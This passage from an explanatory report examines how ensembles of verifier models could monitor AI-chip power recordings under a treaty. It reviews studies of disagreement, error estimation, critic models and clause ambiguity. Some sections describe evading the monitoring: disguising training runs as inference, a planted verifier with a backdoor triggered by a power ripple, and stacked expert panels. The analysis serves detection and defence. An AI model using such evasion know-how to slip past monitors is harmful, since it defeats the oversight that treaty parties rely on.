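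Training can also make members too similar. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks and checked whether the error rose along the straight line between their weights. If it doesn't rise, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. Small learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and large batches of examples tended to keep a pair in the same basin, while differences between their training data could lead them to different ones.

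Hepburn and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights stay connected. If both states adapted the same publicly available model, their verifiers would probably share more mistakes than if each had started from scratch. Their separate recordings should reduce this overlap.

### Would one larger model do as well?

Abe and colleagues doubt that the spread of an ensemble adds much to what its members' own uncertainty shows. They split an ensemble's uncertainty as the entropy formula does, into the members' own uncertainty and a part due to disagreement. But they measure uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so the part due to disagreement is the spread. They tested ten ensembles of five networks on one image collection and three on another. The spread was higher on unfamiliar images, as earlier work had found. But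 when they compared only images on which the members' own uncertainty was the same, the spread was nearly identical for familiar and unfamiliar images. The differences were at most a few percentage points, and some were not statistically significant. The spread was higher on unfamiliar images because the members themselves were less certain, which an operator could see from each member's probabilities without comparing members.

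They also compared four small networks with one larger network. The two had almost the same Brier score, and their gains over a single small network were strongly correlated across images. This is roughly what one would expect if the spread of an ensemble's predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, which a better model would reduce. It still weakens the case that ensembles are especially good at detecting unfamiliar data.

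Some evidence favours ensembles. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, a network's basic pattern detectors, and found no improvement under medium or strong shift. But doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many, so the comparison was unequal. The brain scans also seem to favour ensembles, because disagreement rose several times more than a single network's uncertainty. However, Shet and colleagues compared percentage rises in two different quantities, and disagreement was very small to begin with. They also didn't compare scans with equal member uncertainty or train a larger network. The bearing test points towards Abe's side for a different reason. The logistic regression's own confidence predicted its errors better than any score based on all three models, partly because the other two models were so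 poor.

On balance, the objection seems right for copies of one network made by one developer. If state A only wants a more accurate verifier with better probabilities, it should consider training a bigger one. The reason to use several verifiers in a treaty is that neither state would trust a model built by the other, however large. Abe and colleagues' experiments don't address this, because none of their models came from a party with an interest in the answer.

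### What operators could learn from an alarm

Disagreement is useful as a warning only if there is a baseline to compare it with. Shet and colleagues could report rises of 23% and 31% only because they had clean versions of the same scans, and the raw disagreement had no obvious threshold. Operators would need recordings of confirmed activity from the same kind of site, and they would do better to compare averages over many recordings than to react to a single one.

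If the average disagreement for one site then rose by a quarter, the operators would have good reason to think that its recordings had changed. They would not know whether the cause was a new chip, a faulty meter or an attempt to disguise training, which verdicts were wrong, or whether the error rate had risen by a similar amount. The sensible response would be to inspect the site and label some of its recordings. If the verifiers agreed again after training on the new labels, the cause was probably that the recordings had been unfamiliar, but this could be true of both innocent and deliberately disguised recordings.

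The alarm's silence is weaker evidence than its going off. State B could avoid setting it off by making its training runs resemble ordinary inference, and an honest change of equipment could produce data on which all the verifiers make the same mistake. Random checks of unanimous verdicts would quickly catch a collapse in accuracy. If 28.7% of those verdicts were wrong, as in the bearing test, ten checks would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one error. Finding rare errors would take many more checks. A second set of verifiers using a different measurement, such as network traffic, would also help, since a new chip that misleads every power-based verifier may not mislead those.

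## Copies trained on the same data: disagreement as an estimate of error

An ensemble's alarm means that a site's recordings have probably changed, but it does not show how many verdicts are now wrong. Around 2020, researchers found that the rate at which two networks trained in the same way disagree is often close to the error rate of each. If this also held for power recordings, state A could train two copies of its verifier and estimate how often each is wrong at state B's data centres by comparing their verdicts on unlabelled recordings from those sites.

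### An unexpected match

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate sets of examples disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Two verifiers that are each 97% accurate would then disagree on about 30 recordings in 1,000, half the 60 they would disagree on if they never made the same mistake. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this remains nearly true when both networks learn from the same examples and differ only in their starting weights or in the order of the examples.

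They trained several types of network on three collections of small images. For each combination of training options, such as the network's width, they trained two copies and counted how often the two labelled a test image differently. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes.

| What differed between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
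|---|---|---|
| Examples and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Examples only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Copies of a model trained on the same data disagree slightly less often than they make errors. In most pairs, the error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two rates stayed close even when training on only 2,000 images pushed the error rate above 50%. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between training options.

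Nakkiran and Bansal found that many images had more disagreement than error and many others had more error than disagreement, and the two kinds happened to balance out. This rules out the simple explanation that every copy gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. If that were true, a copy would match the truth on a hard image exactly as often as it matched another copy, so error and disagreement would be equal on every image.

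### Proof for two verdicts

Jiang and colleagues trace this balance to the calibration of the whole group of copies. If state A trains a very large number of copies, the group is calibrated when, among all recordings that a share *q* of the copies labels "violation", a share *q* really are violations.

Consider only the recordings with the same *q*.

- Two random copies disagree if one votes "violation" and the other doesn't. This has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
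- A random copy is wrong if it clears a violation or accuses an innocent site. By calibration, a recording is a violation with probability *q*, and the copy clears it with probability 1 − q. The recording is innocent with probability 1 − q, and the copy accuses with probability *q*. The total is again 2q(1 − q).

The error and disagreement rates are therefore equal at every value of *q*, and so are their averages over all recordings. If 90% of the copies vote "violation", both rates are 18%.

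If the copies' votes are calibrated, the truth behaves like the vote of one more copy. In the high-low game, the truth was one more random draw from the version space. Calibration is a weaker condition than that, because it only has to hold on average over recordings with the same vote split.

The proof covers averages over many pairs of copies. In the experiments, a single pair usually came close to the average. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, and their theory doesn't explain it.

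Without calibration, suppose that a share *r* of the recordings are violations when a share *q* of the copies votes that way. The same two steps then give

error − disagreement = (r − q)(1 − 2q)

The difference is zero when the copies split evenly, whatever the truth is, but it can be large when they are nearly unanimous. With *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, disagreement is 18% but the error is 42%. In the example of the new chip that reads 3, every copy predicts "training" when the correct answer is "inference", so disagreement is 0 and the error is 100%. Disagreement and error can also differ when the outcome is random. Well-trained copies all predict heads for the biased coin, so they never disagree, although they are often wrong.

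### The objection that the argument is circular

Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that 2q(1 − q) is the error the group would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities. Claiming that disagreement equals error is therefore close to assuming that the group's forecast of its own error is right. State A would need labels from a new site to check whether the group is calibrated on recordings from there, and with those labels it could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper, though they think calibration may be safe to assume on familiar data.

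Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on new CIFAR-10 images and on a second collection that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. In both collections, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall in the second. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, so error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. This seems to be a real regularity that calibration doesn't explain.

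Disagreement does not match error under every change in the data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. An operator without labels could not have told these three cases from the rest. This seems to me the decisive point for a treaty body, which would rely on the estimate mainly at sites where it has no labels.

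### Agreement on the line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) partly answers the objection. Earlier work had shown that when many models' accuracy on familiar data is plotted against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall on a straight line. Finding that line requires labels from the shifted data. Baek and colleagues plotted how often pairs of neural networks agree on each kind of data, which requires no labels, and found that these points fall on nearly the same line.

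They estimate accuracy on new data as follows:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees, on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
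4. Put each network's familiar accuracy into the same line to predict its accuracy on the new data.

For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. By this line, a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs should have about 81% accuracy in fog. The true accuracy line, with *a* = 0.834 and *b* = −0.228, gives 80%.

On eight shifts where the points fell on a line, the average prediction error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. For satellite images it was 1.3 points, compared with 9.0 points when agreement was treated as accuracy. On tissue slides from other hospitals and pictures from wildlife cameras, the points did not fall on a line, and the predictions were off by about 5 points. Operators can check whether the points fall on a line without labels, but they need labels to check calibration. The networks can have different designs,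 and saved stages of a single training run worked almost as well as separate networks, so state A could use the method alone.

Part of the objection remains, because the check shows whether agreement follows a line, but only past experience links that line to accuracy. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) notes that anyone who uses such an estimate implicitly assumes that the pattern will hold for the next shift. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. For random forests and logistic regressions, the agreement line had a different slope or height, so the method would not suit verifiers like those in the bearing test.

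Later work has extended the method but has not settled why it works. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts it to large pre-trained models. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither line appears under every shift. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) still treats both the equality and the line as observations, and notes that this literature gives no conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

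*Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds a complex model's error without depending on calibration, by comparing the model with a simpler one whose error has a proven limit. For plain error rates, the complex model's error is at most the simple model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. If both states trust a simple verifier that errs on at most 5% of recordings, and state B's verifier differs from it on 2%, then state B's verifier errs on at most 7%, apart from sampling error. This holds even if state B built its verifier in bad faith. But the 5% limit has to hold for the recordings in question, and a verifier with a 7% error rate could still miss a few deliberately chosen violations.

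### Critics trained to disagree

Copies of a network disagree by chance. One can also train a model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed model as often as possible on new data while matching it on labelled data. If the labelled data determine the answers for the new cases, the critic will disagree on few of them.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test called the Detectron on this idea. It looks for changes in the inputs that could make a model unreliable:

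1. Train a critic of the same type as the deployed model. One more correct answer on the labelled data counts for more than contradictions on all the new cases together, so the critic can't buy disagreement with mistakes.
2. Set aside the new cases that the critic disputes and train another critic on the rest, up to five in total. Record the share of new cases that any critic disputed.
3. Repeat this 100 times with unseen familiar cases in place of the new ones, to learn how much critics dispute when nothing has changed.
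4. Raise an alarm if the share from step 2 exceeds 95% of the shares from step 3.

The table shows how often the test detected a real change, compared with a test based on the disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble. Both had a false alarm rate of 5%.

| New data | Ensemble, 10 cases | Critics, 10 cases | Ensemble, 50 cases | Critics, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 23% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
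| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10% | 97% | 13% | 96% |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 2% | 24% | 32% | 82% |

A version that used the entropy of the critics' averaged predictions did even better on the heart patients, detecting the change in 45% of trials with ten cases and in all trials with 50. In the photograph experiment, the cases on which critics first disagreed with the deployed model also tended to be those it got wrong.

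Critics trained for too long learn to disagree on almost all data, so their disagreement no longer separates familiar data from unfamiliar data. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on held-back familiar data drops by more than 5%. They also warn that the test may miss harmful changes if the type of model is too simple.

### From disagreement to a limit on error

Rosenfeld and Garg use a critic to estimate how bad the error could be. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* of two models as their disagreement rate on new data minus their disagreement rate on familiar data. The truth can stand in for one of the models, which gives an exact identity:

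error on new data = error on familiar data + discrepancy between model and truth

Nobody can compute the last term without labels. But if some critic reaches a discrepancy at least as large as the truth's, one can use the critic's instead and get an upper limit. Suppose state A's verifier errs on 3% of familiar recordings, and the best critic contradicts it on 2% of familiar recordings and 20% of new ones. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the limit is 21% plus an allowance for sampling. With *m* familiar and *n* new recordings and an accepted failure probability δ, the allowance is

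√((m + 4n) × ln(1/δ) / (2mn))

or 4.8 points for 5,000 recordings of each kind and δ = 0.01.

In tests on 11 image collections with networks trained in ordinary ways, the limit held in 98.9% of cases when the critic worked from the network's output scores. Four earlier methods aim for accurate estimates rather than safe ones, and even the best of them avoided underestimating the error in only 30% of cases. But the limit was off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the most accurate earlier method.

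The limit assumes that nobody chose the true labels to make the model fail. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this reasonable for ordinary data, but it generally does not hold under a treaty, where state B decides what its chips do and may choose a disguise because state A's verifier misreads it.

They also found that the limit is less reliable when the training method pushes a network to represent old and new data alike, because a critic that works from those representations then has little to contradict. With output scores, the limit held in only 75% of these cases. A state that wanted its verifier to look safe could train it this way, so the other state's critic should work from the raw recordings.

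### A flaw in the training objective

A count of disagreements doesn't change smoothly as the weights change, so developers train critics with a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the substitutes used by Ginsberg and by Rosenfeld can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the critic that scores best on the substitute may not be the one that disagrees most.

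Ginsberg's substitute can make the critic agree with the deployed model when it should disagree. Suppose there are five possible answers, and a certain kind of case has weight 1 in the new data and 0.5 in the familiar data. The critic should contradict the deployed model on these cases, because it gains more on the new data than it loses on the familiar data. But the substitute divides the weight of 1 equally among the four other answers, giving each 0.25. The deployed model's answer has a weight of 0.5, so the critic chooses it. With only two possible answers, the one other answer gets the full weight of 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

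Marchant and colleagues propose a substitute that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the deployed model's answer, and they prove that it avoids the flaw. They tested it on the heart data, using the original five grades of severity instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis. Over 500 repetitions, they measured the chance that a changed sample scores higher than an unchanged one. With ten patients per sample, this chance was 0.908 for their substitute and 0.821 for Ginsberg's. With 50 patients, both were close to 1. Their substitute also found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of network and shift. But with either substitute, the error limits failed more often than they should when δ was small.

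The older substitutes are equivalent to the new one for a verifier that answers only "training" or "not training". The flaw would matter if the verifier also distinguished inference from non-AI computing.

### The room left for a planted dissenter

Critics were designed to study changes in data. Using them against a planted dissenter is an inference that none of these experiments tested. But like a critic, a planted dissenter must pass every labelled test and then depart from the honest verdict on live cases. The largest disagreement a critic reaches under those conditions therefore measures how much a dissenter could disagree without failing a labelled test.

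In the high-low game, suppose state A puts its threshold in the middle of the interval that the labels leave open. A critic that must fit the labels can put its threshold at the top of the interval and disagree with state A on half of it. This disagreement averages about 8% of recordings after ten random labels and about 4.5% after twenty, because more labels narrow the interval.

Large networks can hide exceptions that no threshold can, so having many labels is not enough to constrain them. Rosenfeld and Garg note that any dissenter with a discrepancy Δ can serve as a detector that tells new data from familiar data with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. So if no detector can tell test recordings from live ones with more than 60% accuracy, no dissenter can have a discrepancy above 20 points. The more closely the tests resemble live cases, the smaller a dissenter's discrepancy must be, which is an argument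 for hiding control cases among the live ones. The discrepancy can be larger at an unfamiliar site, or if state B adds a ripple only to its own power supply.

State B gains nothing by contradicting state A about innocent recordings, so state A should train the critic to disagree in only one direction, answering "inference" where state A's own verifier answers "training". A small discrepancy would not rule out a backdoor. A backdoor triggered by a ripple in 1% of recordings would add only one percentage point to the discrepancy, and state B may need to hide violations in no more recordings than that.

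A critic's result is also only a lower estimate of the room for disagreement, because state B may search harder, use a larger network or ignore the stopping rules that keep an honest critic from overfitting. If the critic finds a lot of room, state A knows that passing the labelled tests proves little about a verifier, but if it finds almost none, state A learns mainly that its own search failed.

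The figure doesn't show whether state B has used the room. To investigate that, state A could train several honest verifiers with different designs and data and measure how often they disagree on the same recordings. Suppose they differ from one another on 3% of recordings, a critic reaches 20%, and state B's verifier differs from them on 15%. Bad faith then becomes more plausible, although state B may simply have trained on very different recordings. Either way, the recordings on which the critic disagrees are good candidates for inspection, because each label obtained there removes some of the room.

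## Questions that divide people: ambiguity or ignorance

A label from an inspection leaves a verifier less room to dissent only if the case has one right answer. The fine-tuning case may not have one, because the rule is unclear. A case shows *honest ambiguity* if competent, sincere judges differ on it because the rule or the evidence allows more than one reading. Inspections can supply missing facts but can't fix a badly drafted clause, so a treaty body needs some way to tell whether a disagreement comes from ignorance or ambiguity.

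Ambiguity also makes errors harder to predict from a model's uncertainty. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that six uncertainty scores predicted language models' wrong answers better on questions with one plausible answer than on questions with several. One of the scores, semantic entropy, groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter. On clear questions a high value meant many errors, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar at low and high values.

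### One hundred opinions per question

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured how much people disagree on questions that are supposed to have one answer. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. In two thirds of the items, participants read a short context and a statement, and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the rest, they pick the likelier of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

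Two thirds of the items in ChaosNLI come from older collections in which five people had judged each item. The researchers kept only items on which just three of the five had chosen the majority label, so this part of ChaosNLI overstates how often people disagree about ordinary sentences.

In one item, the context describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with it. Of the 100 participants, 50 judged the statement definitely correct and 50 chose "neither". Both answers are reasonable. Some people presumably count any parachute descent as a fall to safety, while others notice that the context mentions no danger.

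In another item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 people, 93 chose "neither", presumably because headphones can be silent. The original five votes were the same for this item and the parachute item, with three for "definitely correct" and two for "neither", so both were labelled "definitely correct". That label hid an even split on the parachute item and contradicted nearly all of the 100 people on the headphones item. In the two older collections, the majority among 100 votes differed from the majority among the original five for 25% and 32% of the relabelled items.

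Careless participants could also produce splits. To limit this, the researchers collected items on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed, used them as an entrance test, and later hid them among the real items at a rate of one in ten. They blocked anyone whose accuracy on the hidden items fell below 75%. Accuracy on these items settled at around 92%, and people who get 92% of clear items right don't split 50–50 through carelessness alone. The splits also repeated. When a separate group of 100 people judged a sample of the items, their vote shares closely matched those of the first group, and were much closer to them than the probabilities from any language model the researchers tried. (The study dates from 2020. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, has since used the same votes to study nine newer models.)

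Human disagreement is evidence that a question is ambiguous only if the people asked have the knowledge it requires. If a hundred people guessed an obscure digit of π, their answers would split in a repeatable way even though the question has one answer. ChaosNLI meets this condition fairly well because its items require little more than ordinary English. For a treaty clause about AI training, the people asked would need to understand both the law and the technology.

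### When models and people divide on different cases

If models disagreed on the same cases as people, polling models would be an inexpensive way to find those cases. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested this with eight image classifiers of three basic designs (three ResNets, three EfficientNets and two MobileNets). One test set, FER+, had 3,572 images of faces, each labelled with an emotion by up to ten people. The other, CIFAR-10H, had 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. The classifiers had trained on a single label per image, which for the faces was the majority's choice.

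| Votes | Faces (FER+) | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10H) |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous, models unanimous | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| People divided, models divided | 38.5% | 13.9% |

People were more likely to disagree about an image when the models did. People disagreed about 88% of the faces that divided the models, compared with 72% of all faces, and the figures for CIFAR-10H were 85% and 64%. But agreement among the models was a weak sign of agreement among people. In both collections, people disagreed about roughly 60% of the images on which all eight models gave the same answer.

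Singh and Pakrashi consider these images the dangerous ones, because checking whether the models agree would not send them to a human expert. The CIFAR-10H figure probably exaggerates the danger. One stray vote among 51 counts as division, and if each person slipped 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images would have at least one stray vote. The average human disagreement on CIFAR-10H is about what two dissenting votes in 51 would produce. The faces are stronger evidence, because a slip is less likely among ten votes than among 51, and emotions are hard to read.

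The results are similar for the amount of disagreement. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces. The vote entropy of all eight models did no better, with correlations of 0.315 on CIFAR-10H and 0.421 on the faces.

The researchers also split the models' disagreement into two parts. Disagreement within a family is the average distance of each model's probabilities from its family's mean, and disagreement between families is the average distance of each family's mean from the overall mean. Between-family disagreement correlated with human disagreement at 0.471 on the faces and only 0.174 on CIFAR-10H. The ratio of between-family to within-family disagreement tended to fall as people disagreed more, with correlations of −0.314 on the faces and −0.184 on CIFAR-10H. Such ratios are unstable when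 both parts are close to zero, as they must be for many of these images. Still, a dispute only between the two states' models seems to be slightly weaker evidence of ambiguity than one that also divides each state's models.

When models disagree on a question but people agree, the models are missing something that people know. The cause may be too little data, an unfamiliar input, or a faulty or altered model, but the question is probably clear, and a few human labels should be enough to answer it. Comparing models is most useful in these cases. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, comparing models became less effective at exposing confident errors as a model's own answers varied more.

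When people disagree about a question and models don't, the models have probably all learned the same convention. If six people see fear in a face and four see surprise, the training set records only the majority label, fear. Verifier models trained on one office's rulings would likewise agree about clauses that outside lawyers dispute. A treaty body could discover this only by showing people some of the verdicts on which the models were unanimous.

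### Restating the clause

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models at declared inference sites but does not define "train". Logs from a site in state B show that the chips spent nine days adjusting the weights of a finished model. Each state's verifier is a language model that receives the logs and the clause. State A's verifier puts the probability of a violation at 0.95, and state B's puts it at 0.05.

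Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a test that suits this kind of dispute:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each of which removes the ambiguity in a different way. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the United States.
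2. The answering model receives the question with each clarification in turn.
3. If the answers differ between clarifications, the researchers attribute that part of the uncertainty to the wording. They attribute the uncertainty that remains within each clarification to the model's ignorance.

The formula splits entropy the same way as for a committee of models, but with clarifications of the question in place of the members. Because the same model answers every time and only the wording changes, the mutual information measures ambiguity instead of ignorance. This assumes that ambiguity is the only reason a well-informed model would be unsure.

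In the treaty case, the two states would put each reading to both verifiers. The results might show a dispute about words or a dispute about facts:

| Question put to the verifiers | Dispute about words (A, B) | Dispute about facts (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| The clause as written | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| "Train" covers any change to a model's weights | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.08 |
| "Train" covers only pre-training | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.03 |

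In the dispute about words, the verifiers agree once they use the same definition, so their disagreement was about what "train" means. In the dispute about facts, they still disagree when both use the broad definition. State B's verifier apparently treats the nine days as ordinary inference, and an inspection could show whether it is right.

The test can also reveal ambiguity when a model answers confidently. State A's verifier gave 0.95 for the clause as written, but its answers under the two readings average 0.5. If both readings are equally plausible, that average corresponds to 1 bit of uncertainty, of which about 0.76 comes from the wording.

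Hou and colleagues tested how well the method's ambiguity score picked out questions that people had marked as ambiguous. They measured the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one, which is 50% for random scores. On a set of factual questions, the result was 71.7% with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8% with the correct clarifications, which people had written for the dataset. An ensemble that gave one model different sets of worked examples reached only 53.6%. The method's weak point is therefore finding the possible readings of a question, which treaty lawyers could do themselves.

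Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, repeated the test with newer models. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.0%, almost the same as the 2023 result, and two other models scored about 64%. On questions about images and requests for database queries, no model reached 60%. Nahum and colleagues identify two ways in which a model's ignorance can distort the ambiguity score:

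- It can hide ambiguity. A model that knows little may give the same guess under every reading.
- It can create false ambiguity. A model may answer differently when two clarifications mean the same thing in different words.

The scores for ambiguity and ignorance should be unrelated, but they had correlations of up to about 0.5. Replacing the answering model with a smaller one also changed how well the test worked, even though the questions and clarifications stayed the same.

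One method measures uncertainty from clarifications of a question instead of answers to it. A model groups the clarifications that mean the same thing, estimates how plausible each group is, and computes the entropy of that distribution. The method scored 63.3% on average across the three kinds of question, compared with 60.9% for the better of two methods that use answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times less text. The gain is modest, and both methods are far from reliable.

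For a treaty, comparing verdicts is better for resolving a particular dispute, while comparing readings is better for finding clauses to amend. An ambiguous question can have the same answer under each reading. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same one whether it is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Similarly, if the chips in state B had pre-trained a new model, it would be a violation under both readings of "train", and the inspectors would not need to settle the definition. To guard against false ambiguity, the inspectors could also include two wordings of the same reading and check that each verifier gives nearly the same probability for both.

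A long clause may contain several undefined terms. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) divides the uncertainty among the parts of the input, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Across several models, the method tended to give ambiguous inputs higher scores than clear ones. A drafting committee could use it to look for the word that makes a clause ambiguous, though the researchers tested it on everyday sentences and questions, which are much simpler than treaty law.

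### Two answers to the same question

The clarification test only works if someone can list the possible readings of a question. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid this requirement by collecting two independent answers to each question. They train a model to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. A model that has learned the true distribution of answers should make the same prediction both times, because the first answer gives it no new information about the second. If the prediction changes, the model hasn't learned that distribution.

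One answer per question is not enough to tell whether people disagree about individual questions. Suppose experts judge many cases and half of the verdicts are "violation". Every case may divide the experts evenly, or half of the cases may be clear violations and the other half clearly innocent. With one verdict per case, the two situations look the same. With two verdicts per case from different experts, the verdicts agree half the time in the first situation and always in the second.

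In each row of the table below, the model has learned the overall pattern but cannot tell the cases apart, so it starts at 50%.

| True verdicts of the experts | Prediction after one expert says "violation" | Variance from ignorance | Variance from ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 50–50 on every case | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% say "violation" on half the cases, 10% on the other half | 82% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
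| All say "violation" on half the cases, none on the other half | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

For the middle row, the chance that two experts both say "violation" is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that the first one does gives 0.82. Johnson and colleagues then compute the variance that comes from ignorance as

V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

where p(y) is the predicted probability of answer *y*, and p(y | y) is the predicted probability of a second *y* after a first. Here it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The square root is 0.4, exactly the gap between the prediction of 50% and the true shares of 90% and 10%. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer at 50% is 0.25, and the remaining 0.09 is the experts' own disagreement.

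If the model is calibrated on pairs of answers, the true share lies within √(V/0.05) of the prediction in at least 95% of cases with a given V. When V = 0.001, that distance is about 14 percentage points.

Johnson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10H to predict the labels of two randomly chosen people per image. Their best network estimated its average squared error at 0.054, close to the true value of 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 from its disagreement, against a true value of 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding classes. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its true error rose to 0.148. The estimate from pairs rose to 0.153, against a true value of 0.150. The eight networks agreed with one another because they missed the same things, so the ensemble underestimated its error, while the pairs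 of human answers made it possible to measure how much the model was missing.

Later work mostly concerns the guarantee. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* extends the idea from two answers per question to any number, but the data required grow quickly with each additional answer. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that a model can be right on average across all the cases to which it gives 50%, yet wrong both about those where it reports high ignorance and about those where it reports low ignorance, so it proposes checking each group separately. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), a model's variance can be interpreted as ignorance only if both its average and its variance are right.

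One of the scores that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested is a version without experts. It measures how much a model's answers change when its earlier answers are put back into the prompt. This is much cheaper than using experts, but a model that is confidently wrong may not change its answers, and would then appear well informed.

For the clause on training, the treaty body could write a few thousand invented cases, have two experts judge each one separately from the same file, and train a verifier on the pairs of verdicts. Suppose the verifier gives the fine-tuning case a 50% chance of being a violation. If its estimate stays near 50% after it receives one expert's verdict of "violation", experts are divided on such cases, and the parties should amend the clause. If the estimate jumps to 82%, the verifier cannot yet distinguish which kind of case this is, and more evidence or more expert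 opinions would help. A few thousand cases would be limited evidence, and the guarantee does not extend to kinds of activity that the invented cases left out.

The test needs two experts who answer independently. If both always came from the same ministry, one verdict would predict the other even on an ambiguous clause, and the test would mistake ambiguity for ignorance. If each state always supplied one expert, and both followed their state's instructions, they would always disagree. After a first "violation", the predicted chance of a second would fall from 50% to 0%, giving V = −0.25, although a variance cannot be negative. Johnson and colleagues saw some negative values because their networks had overfitted, but a large, persistent negative value would show that the experts were not answering independently.

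### Ambiguous to whom?

Both tests depend on there being a right group of people to ask. Nie and colleagues regard disagreement as a property of the population that answers, and theirs was made up of paid online workers who had passed a screening test. Negotiators who remember what they meant by "train" might find the clause clear when outside lawyers do not. Members of a profession in one state may also agree on a reading that their counterparts in the other have never heard of. So a treaty body can't measure how ambiguous a clause is until the parties have agreed whose judgement counts.

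A dishonest party could exploit this. State B could fill half of the panel with experts ordered to clear it, while state A's experts all report a violation. If the treaty body draws both experts for each case at random from this panel, the second verdict is independent of the first. The prediction for the second verdict therefore stays at 50%, V is zero, and the result is identical to honest ambiguity. The paired-answer test can show that a panel is divided but not whether the division is sincere. Control items like those in ChaosNLI would not help much, since a strategic expert can answer every clear item correctly and dissent only on contested ones.

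Counting the votes by state would help show whether ambiguous wording explains the disagreement. If it does, experts should be divided within each state as well as between states. If 95% of state A's experts see a violation and 95% of state B's do not, the wording is probably not the whole explanation. This pattern would justify looking further, but it wouldn't establish bad faith, because experts from different legal traditions could honestly disagree in the same way.

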